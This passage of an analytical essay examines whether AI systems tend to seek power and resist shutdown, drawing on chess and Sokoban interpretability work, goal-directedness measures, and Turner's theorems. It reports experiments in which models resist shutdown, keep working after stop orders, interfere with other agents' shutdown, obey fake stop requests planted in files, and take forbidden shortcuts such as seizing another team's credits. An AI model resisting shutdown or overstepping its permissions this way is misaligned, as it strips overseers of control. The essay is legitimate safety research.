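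Hubinger and colleagues used chess as one example of a varied task. In 2019 the best chess programs combined a network with a hand-written search. They thought that a network trained to play well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Researchers have since looked for this kind of learned search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally uses a hand-written search guided by a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once, in 15 layers, and gives a probability for each legal move. Playing this way, it still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

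They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker one does not, because looking ahead is most likely to matter in these positions. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then checkmates on another square. They wanted to know whether the network already represents that later move when it chooses the first one.

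In one experiment, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the strong network's answer changed but the weak one's hardly did. They then ran the strong network on the original board, but replaced its internal values for a single square with those from the altered board. If the network relies on the information at that square, its answer should get worse. Replacing the values for the square where the player's later move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent cut was from 50% to about 37%.

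Another experiment tested the connections that carry information between squares. One of these often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first move. Setting this connection, one number among about 1.5 million, to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values. It identified the player's later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

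This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but looking ahead along one line of play is not a search. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, as an optimiser in Hubinger's sense would have to. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly fills this gap. He reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

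Chess is also a favourable case for finding search inside a network. Leela's developers train the network to reproduce the results of the hand-written search, which encourages it unusually directly to learn a search of its own.

### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

Even when a network contains a working look-ahead, it may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers favour the winning move, but the final layers replace it with a worse one. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected using much the same filters. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the player can force checkmate.

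Jenner's experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When they adjusted the values in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training procedure would not have taught the network these mistakes, because the hand-written search puts an average of 93% of its effort on the correct move in these positions. The preference probably comes from ordinary games, where caution usually works.

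I think this matters for the power-seeking argument in two ways. First, an engineer who found a search inside a network and read off its objective still could not be sure what the network would do. For example, a habit of caution might override a plan to resist shutdown. Second, and less comfortingly, a system might keep power without having worked out that power is useful. In these puzzles, the network holds on to its pieces and guards its king when giving something up would win the game. That looks like a small case of keeping power for no good reason, and it comes from habit rather than calculation.

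Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, including a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. There, too, the correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but the late layers override it.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a type of network that learns the game by reinforcement learning alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the rules. It still solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move.

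In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

For the first condition, the researchers trained probes on the network's internal values to predict, square by square, where the player would go next and which way it would push each box. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

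The evidence for evaluation is less formal. Bush and colleagues watched routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw the network drop a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the player stand still for five steps, the plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

To test whether the network acts on its plans, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then added values to its internal state that represented "never go here" along the short route, and values that pointed along the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials, and in similar levels it pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. With random values of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

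Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Its internal state consists of 96 grids, called channels. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that the player or a box will move from that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only because the first group is larger.

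The network builds a route by copying high values from each square to the next. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and delete it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers which act as agents now exist. They add that what this one has learned to value differs slightly from its reward. In training, the network loses 0.1 points for every step, but the values in its channels do not represent the length of a route. It tends to choose short routes only because they usually connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

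Whether this network is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense depends on what counts as representing an objective. The same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, and Taufeeque and colleagues say only that these numbers resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each action is. Hubinger and colleagues had already admitted that no general and precise definition was available. But the network does form alternatives, keep some and discard others, which is much closer to search than anything a tree does.

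### Why planning in a game is not enough

These experiments show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, which was an open question in 2019. The power-seeking argument, though, also depends on what the plans are about.

The Sokoban network's plans consist only of moves on a grid. With a small change to its parameters, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a level 40 squares wide, though it had trained only on levels 10 squares wide, but its plans were still moves on a grid. The network cannot represent the computer it runs on or the person who could turn it off. Shutdown is not a position in Sokoban, so no plan can score higher by avoiding it. The network could therefore be a perfect mesa-optimiser and still have no use for power outside the game.

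The case would be different if a network planned over real-world events and scored its plans by results that power would improve, but we can't infer this from the games. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but say we don't yet know whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

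A language model may not need to search within its layers. If it writes down three plans, notes the drawbacks of each and picks one, then the model and its text together arguably contain a search, with an objective that the user typed in. Whether this counts as search inside the system again depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Either way, the written plans would show that the options included real-world actions, which experiments on Sokoban cannot show.

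### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Reading a network's internal values is slow, and for many systems we can observe only what they do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn his idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

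The calculation begins with a possible goal, written as a utility function U. We then need to know what behaviour the goal predicts. Predicting perfect play would be unfair to a clumsy system, so MacDermott and colleagues use a whole family of predictions, one for each level of skill. At each level they assume as little as possible, which means taking the most random behaviour that achieves that level of utility. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a is

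p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × U(b)) over all available actions b)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of taking action a in the current situation, and β stands for skill. If β is zero, the prediction is random choice. As β grows, the prediction approaches always choosing the best action. If β is negative, the prediction is that the system will avoid good outcomes.

MEG is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family, minus the accuracy of a blind guess among the n available actions:

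MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(a) − log(1/n)]

The average is over the actions that the system really takes. Where there are several decisions, we add up the terms for each one.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. It can go towards the cheese (utility 1) or away (utility −1). Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a β of 0.69. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

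If we had predicted "towards" with a probability of 0.95, we would have gained a little on most trials but lost heavily on the rest, and the difference would have been only 0.05. The same calculation for other mice gives these values:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | β of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
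| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because the score measures how well the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour, not whether the mouse reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

They also tested the measure in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal region larger, even though the agent still played perfectly. Reaching a goal that is easy to reach is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

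### What the score depends on

MEG avoids the triviality problem only if we choose the right outcomes to measure. Any system that behaves in a fixed way, including the robot that just twitches, gets the maximum score when we measure goals over its own movements. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

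A rolling ball can still have a high MEG. Suppose the ground slopes left half the time and right the other half, and we treat the direction the ball rolls as its choice and its final height as the outcome. The ball always rolls down, so the goal "get as low as possible" predicts its direction perfectly, and its MEG is 0.69, as high as the best mouse's. The score is this high because the formula compares the goal's predictions only with a blind guess, and not with predictions from physics, which would be just as accurate.

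The ball and the mouse differ in how they respond to change. In 2022 Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test under which a system counts as an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different consequences. The ball rolls into a shallow dip at the end of the slope even if a deep valley lies just over a ridge behind it, whereas the mouse soon goes elsewhere if the cheese starts to give it electric shocks. This test excludes the ball, but according to MacDermott and colleagues it gives only a yes or a no, and someone must first label by hand which parts of the causal model describe mechanisms.

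The same weakness appears in Hubinger's maze. As long as every door is red, "reach the door" and "reach something red" predict the system's behaviour equally well, and we cannot use MEG to determine which will still predict it when some doors are another colour. MacDermott and colleagues say that a MEG result applies to the conditions in which the system was observed and may differ in others. This is a serious limitation because the power-seeking argument is mostly about opportunities that a system has not had before. Computing MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the same environment, and may be impractical for large systems.

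One of their theorems is relevant to instrumental goals. If a system can affect a target only through some intermediate quantity, it is at least as goal-directed toward that quantity as toward the target. For example, an agent with a goal for next week must also be goal-directed toward the state of the world tomorrow.

The theorem does not prove that goal-directed systems seek power, although it does show where to look for evidence. Suppose a fundraising program can help a charity only by changing the balance of one bank account, which is then the intermediate quantity. If the charity's work predicts the program's behaviour well, then by the theorem some preference over bank balances must predict it at least as well. That preference could be for exactly £10,000, if this is what the charity needs, rather than for the largest possible balance. Most systems also have several ways to affect what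 they aim at, and in that case the theorem does not apply to any one of them.

### How fully language models use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use the word "goal-directedness" for something different. They give a model a goal and measure how much of its ability it uses to achieve it:

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

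A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

It is hard to find out what a model could have done, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test them separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%, so it needs several readings. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors in that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it took as much care in the full task.

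Suppose there are five blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulation says that a model's measuring skill should give 17.2 centimetres, and its towers average 16.1, then its score is 1.1 ÷ 2.2 = 0.5. (These figures are illustrative.)

In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two equal towers and carrying out a plan despite random interference. Most of the models fell short of a full score, especially when they had to gather information, and they often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on some tasks their results were consistent with a full score. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and agreed with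 other signs of persistence, such as rebuilding a tower after it fell.

These models stopped measuring while another reading would still have helped, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking. That counts against treating the models as expected-utility maximisers, but it is weak evidence about current systems because all eight models are more than a year old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

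The experiment is also limited as evidence about power-seeking because the researchers supplied the goal. A high score would show that a model works hard at what it is asked to do, but would not reveal any goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues still see a connection, because a system has to be very goal-directed before it will use unsafe means to a longer-term end. They also note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A model might therefore fall short of a full score because it is careless or because it has scruples, and these have opposite implications for safety. In a task about stacking blocks, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

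### What each test adds to the argument

An internal search gives the power-seeking argument a mechanism, because it explains how a system could arrive at a plan such as disabling an off switch even if its developers and nothing in its training suggested it. To predict that the system will choose that plan, we also need to know what criterion its search uses to score plans. The forgotten chess puzzles suggest that we need to know what else in the network can override the search, too.

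If a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, we can use it to work out what else the system might do, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. For example, if a delivery system's behaviour fits the goal of maximising the number of parcels it delivers in a week, we can calculate whether twenty vans would serve that goal better than ten, and whether a shutdown on Wednesday would be worth preventing. We can then give the system a chance to acquire more vans or prevent the shutdown in a controlled setting, and see whether it does what we predicted.

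## The argument that a robust system will resist being switched off

In his comment on Flint's essay, Shah bases his argument for AI risk only on robustness, without assuming that the system has a utility function or runs a search internally. He counts an attempt to switch the system off as another disturbance.

### From useful tasks to resisting shutdown

Shah first builds a vocabulary out of Flint's definition:

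- A task is an environment together with a target set. He has in mind tasks that somebody might care about, such as building a chair, and not getting the air molecules in a room into one particular arrangement.
- An AI system solves a task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system with that target set.
- Its performance is how quickly the combined system reaches the target and how robust it is on the way.
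- Its generality depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it performs on them.

A robot that assembles chairs in an empty workshop does one task. It performs better if it can still assemble them while people walk through and move its tools, and it is more general if it can also lay bricks.

Shah argues that people will apply AI systems to more and more economically valuable tasks. Because the real world is complicated and noisy, most of these tasks need something to keep correcting what goes wrong. As systems become more general, they will therefore cope with more kinds of disturbance, "possibly" including people trying to turn them off. We might end up with systems that strongly pursue a target other than the one we wanted. Shah expects this to be bad because of the fragility of value, the idea that what people care about has many parts and an outcome that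 leaves out a few of them could be worth very little.

One of Shah's definitions comes close to assuming that an optimising AI will resist being switched off. He suggests requiring the system to be robust to changes in any human behaviour in its environment, so that an accounting program does not count as an optimising AI merely because it works with an accountant. But switching the system off is a human behaviour, so every optimising AI would resist shutdown by definition. The open question would then be whether anybody will build one, and most useful software would not qualify.

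### What the argument gains and what it cannot express

Shah likes that expected-utility maximisation becomes just one possible design for a general AI. He also likes not needing Hubinger's notions of internal search and a mesa-objective, because a system can solve tasks in Shah's sense whatever goes on inside it. The argument doesn't predict what the system's target will be, and he accepts that people might be able to set it by giving instructions.

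Flint can't express whether an AI is trying to do what its user wants, because that depends on motivation, which he deliberately left out. He suggested that a well-intentioned AI might be one that reaches the user's goal in a wide range of benign conditions but may fail when something unlikely goes wrong. He then conceded that this misses the spirit of the idea, which is to look inside the AI and understand its goals.

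This omission matters for the off switch. Shah remarks that he may be capable of locking puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so someone who saw only his behaviour could not tell that he was capable of it. Likewise, an AI that lets people switch it off may or may not be able to stop them. An AI that is able to and one that isn't have the same basin of attraction, but they are not equally safe. A different instruction might be enough to make the capable one resist, while the other would need new abilities first.

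### Long tasks and "wanting"

In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a behavioural sense, if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is close to Flint's definition, with the word "want" added. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it got rid of the oranges somebody had put in it, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in, even if we knew nothing about its workings.

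Soares claims that wanting in this sense goes with success at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project. Such projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that turned to something else at each one would rarely finish. To finish, a system has to be good at noticing obstacles and dealing with them. Soares concludes that people who try to shut the system down are just another obstacle to it. He adds that the outcome it pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for.

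Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and to the extent that it is, we can't infer much from it about shutdown. A system that finishes long projects must overcome the obstacles in them. It doesn't follow that the system will treat its operator as an obstacle, since most projects don't require anyone to defy the person in charge. It is also unclear what does the wanting. We could ask a language model how to get something done, given everything that has gone wrong, and have a program carry out the answer. The model and program together would want the result in Soares's sense, although the model has only answered a question.

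A later review of the essay, by a reader who accepts much of it, lists three ways in which such systems might still be safe. An AI could want to finish its task but want more strongly to act with integrity when the two conflict. Its wants could take an internal form that doesn't make betraying people look attractive in new situations. Or people could avoid building AI systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The first is the most direct reply to Soares, because it allows an AI to keep working past bugs and still obey an order to stop.

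### Recovering, withstanding and preventing

A tree that loses a branch and grows another recovers from the disturbance. An aircraft that keeps flying after one of its engines fails withstands the disturbance, because its designers gave it more engines than it strictly needs. A shopkeeper who hears about burglaries and fits a stronger lock prevents one. All three make an outcome more robust, but only preventing is power-seeking, because only the shopkeeper acts in advance to keep control of something. (An aircraft that acquired its own spare engines would be another matter.)

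Flint's definition doesn't distinguish these cases. Whether preventing a disturbance counts as robustness depends on how we describe the disturbance. If the disturbance is the power going off, a machine that guards its switch may never face it, and might stop for good if it did. If the disturbance is somebody trying to turn the power off, guarding the switch is one way of coping with it. Shah describes the disturbance in the second way, so his argument can apply to power-seeking, but it can't establish that a system will cope by guarding the switch rather than by some other means.

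A system that is robust to other disturbances may not be robust to shutdown, since a program that has stopped may be unable to restart itself. Noisy tasks mostly reward recovering from disturbances, and a system could become extremely good at recovering while remaining as easy to switch off as before.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) gives an example of improving only at recovery. In its tests, users changed their requests while AI agents were partway through tasks on websites. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse finished work and repair only what no longer fitted the new request. Smaller models did worse the later the change came. An agent can get better at handling such changes without discouraging its user from interrupting.

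Some actions that prevent a shutdown are harmless. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, a Romanian news article, relays the psychologist Peter Marshall's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low. The robot acts before its power fails, but its designers built in this one response to this one problem, and its owner wants it to recharge. The power-seeking argument requires a system that finds ways to keep running that nobody built in, and that uses them against the wishes of the people in charge.

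### A coding agent and two disturbances

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example, which has to make a program pass all its tests, starts with 20 failing tests and can fix one per step. After the eighth step a colleague deletes a file, and three of the repaired tests fail again. The agent fixes them and finishes at step 23 instead of step 20. It recovered without needing to expect the deletion.

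Suppose instead that nothing is deleted, but the operator halts the agent after step 12. Twelve tests pass and eight keep failing, because the halt has taken the system out of its basin of attraction. If the company's servers automatically restart any job that stops, the restarted agent will fix the remaining eight tests. The whole system then withstands the halt because of how the servers are set up, and the agent has contributed nothing to this.

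In another version, the agent reads at step 10 that the operator will halt it two steps later. It could carry on as before, leave notes so that somebody else can finish, ask for more time, or interfere with the halt. Leaving notes makes the target more likely to be reached without taking anything away from the operator, and asking for more time leaves the decision with the operator. To interfere, the agent would have to understand the message, connect it with the unfinished tests, have some means of interfering and choose to use it. A system can meet Flint's definition without meeting any of these conditions.

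The choice of target set also matters. If we add every state in which the agent has stopped because the operator told it to, the halt at step 12 puts the system in its target set. The agent then has no reason to resist the halt, however robust it is to bugs. But provoking the operator into halting it might be easier than fixing 20 tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites a statement of the problem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that rules out both resistance and provocation. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

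Thornley has also proved a theorem to show why a system that carries on with its task would also act to prevent its shutdown. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the shutdown button unpressed, it will reliably act to stop the button being pressed. But he has to assume that the agent has transitive preferences over uncertain outcomes, predicts its own later choices when deciding what to do now, and cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. These assumptions restore much of the utility-maximiser model that Shah was glad to drop. Thorstad responds that a preference for carrying on doesn't have to survive a request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

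### The first shutdown tests and the dispute over them

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models resist shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad describes the fullest version of the experiment, which covered 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down, and the researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

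Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, from July 2025, the company's interpretability team offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

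| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Explicit priority for shutdown over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is complete | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. The clearer instructions also told the model how to comply, because it had sometimes misunderstood how. With those instructions, o3 and o4-mini did not resist in any of 500 runs per condition. The team concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. In a third of the failures in the first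 condition, the model's written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

These results are strong evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, because a model with that drive should have resisted when it learned it would be replaced. They are much weaker evidence against Shah's argument. A system that resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish will stop resisting once the task is done, so we should expect full compliance in the last condition if Shah is right. An instruction that puts shutdown first changes the target, as in the coding example, so the system no longer fails by complying.

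Commenting on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that the models had followed exactly the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that for now they give more weight to explicit instructions. He doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with a task. In reply, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguished a narrow form of this reasoning, in which shutdown would prevent the task at hand, from a general tendency to self-preservation acquired in training. He thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following explained everything the researchers had seen.

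Palisade's side does not claim a survival drive either, and accepts that the models resist largely because of something like a drive to complete tasks. The two sides still disagree about how much this narrow form of resistance should worry us. It is enough for Shah's argument if it appears in important tasks as well as in maths quizzes and if instructions don't reliably override it.

Thorstad doubts that Palisade's experiment can support this extension. It was one study of one task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He reads the results for the other 12 models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. That reading seems too generous for the condition without instructions, where o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most runs, but it is reasonable for the conditions where the models knew what their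 operators wanted.

### Tests in 2026

Instructions also affected how often a newer model resisted shutdown. A report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, describes an October 2026 test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The model resisted shutdown in 39% of runs when it received only a warning, and in 2.56% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

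A much larger experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested models in conditions closer to ordinary work. The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in recorded sessions of coding agents and recorded what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two standard sets of programming tasks and a collection of real conversations with developers. The models could check whether the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on the two sets of tasks and in 1.4% on the conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

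An agent that ignores an order to stop isn't necessarily disobedient. If it can't verify the order, it may be protecting its operator from an impostor. When the researchers took away the means of checking requests, Fable 5's rate of failing to stop on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, but it also stopped for only one of 32 fake requests planted in the files it was reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed real requests more readily in this condition, but it also stopped for 26 of the fake ones.

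Other failures fit Shah's account better. Models sometimes confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, and some said that the task came first or was nearly finished. In all three collections, the rate of non-compliance was lowest when models were told that the team had cancelled the task. We would expect this if models continued partly because their work was unfinished, since a cancellation removes the target, while an order to stop only obstructs it.

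In the sense used here, though, these agents mostly withstood the request rather than preventing it. On the programming tasks, the usual failure was to keep working. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. The goals in the experiment also came from the users' tasks, so the rates are not evidence of how an agent would behave if it pursued some other goal acquired in training.

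Agents may behave differently in a group than alone. *AI 'kill switch' explained*, in the Financial Express, describes a September 2026 study of 17 models by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues. The study found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were controlled experiments, and the rates don't show that such systems could prevent a real shutdown.

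*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the best evidence about what leads models to break rules, and it covers resources as well as shutdown. Ten models did seven kinds of office and computing work, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team or overriding a control that was about to end a job. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), though the rules allowed it in some of those 86. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

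The researchers changed one condition at a time to see what made the shortcuts more common. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding a threat to their existence made almost none. When the official procedure could not work, however, the number of runs with a forbidden shortcut rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it less often if it did nothing for the task. The shortcut's usefulness therefore mattered, as the power-seeking argument requires, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly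 to understand how their test was scored.

In one of the office tasks, a team didn't have enough credits to keep its service running, and the official ways of getting more were blocked. The model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 did better by Shah's measure because it reached the target despite the obstacle. A developer who trains or selects models only for finishing tasks would also prefer GLM-5.1, unless someone checked where the credits came from.

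## The argument that retargetability is enough for power-seeking

A system that can be pointed at many different goals is useful because its owner can give it a new job without rebuilding it. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner has argued that this flexibility is enough to produce power-seeking, even in a system that doesn't maximise anything. He reasons that if most of the outcomes a system could bring about require it to stay in operation or gather resources, then most ways of setting its goal will lead it to do so. Turner and several colleagues first proved a version of this for perfect maximisers. He and his doctoral supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli, then extended it to many other ways of making decisions.

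### The theorem for perfect maximisers

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study a simplified world called a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that determines, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. (The paper came out at a conference in 2021, and Shah, who pressed the triviality problem, is one of its authors.)

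They define the power of a state as the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions:

Power of state s = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average over reward functions R of [the best achievable total from s − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

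Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The theorem compares the options that different actions leave open. Roughly, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. For agents that care about their average reward in the long run, this usually favours avoiding shutdown, because researchers tend to model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and there are normally many other states where it could end up. Unlike the coherence argument, the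 theorem also restricts the agent's preferences, because the rewards attach to states and not to whole histories of behaviour.

Even an optimal agent does not always seek power in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, going north leaves three final states within reach, for a power of 3/4, while going north-east leaves only two of them, for a power of 2/3. Yet with random rewards, north-east is the better choice two times out of three, because going north is a detour unless the best state is the one that north-east can't reach.

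Turner and colleagues caution that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

### Six versions of one utility function

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They begin with a simplified position from Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can finish with either an apple or a cherry, so he survives in two of the three possible outcomes.

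Take a utility function that gives 10 to one outcome, 5 to another and 0 to the third. There are six ways to assign these numbers, and a utility maximiser picks whichever outcome has the 10:

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Four of the six versions favour survival, and the same is true for any three different numbers. Pac-Man doesn't value survival for its own sake under any of these utility functions. He survives under most of them only because he can reach more outcomes by surviving than by dying.

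In either version that favours the ghost, we can swap the ghost's number with the apple's or the cherry's. Each of these four swaps gives a different version that favours survival. The general proof is based on this pairing of versions.

### The counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter and gives a probability for each outcome. The parameter might be a utility function, a reward function or a number. Let A be a smaller set of outcomes, such as dying, and B a larger set that the agent can reach only by staying alive or gaining power. The orbit of a parameter is the set of all versions we can get by permuting it, as in the table above.

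A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one permutation turns every parameter value that makes it more likely to choose A than B into a value that makes it more likely to choose B than A.

It is multiply retargetable, by n permutations, if three conditions hold for the parameters in an orbit that favour A:

1. Each of the n permutations turns every such parameter into one that favours B.
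2. The results are all parameters that the procedure can accept.
3. Two different permutations never give the same result, even when they start from different parameters.

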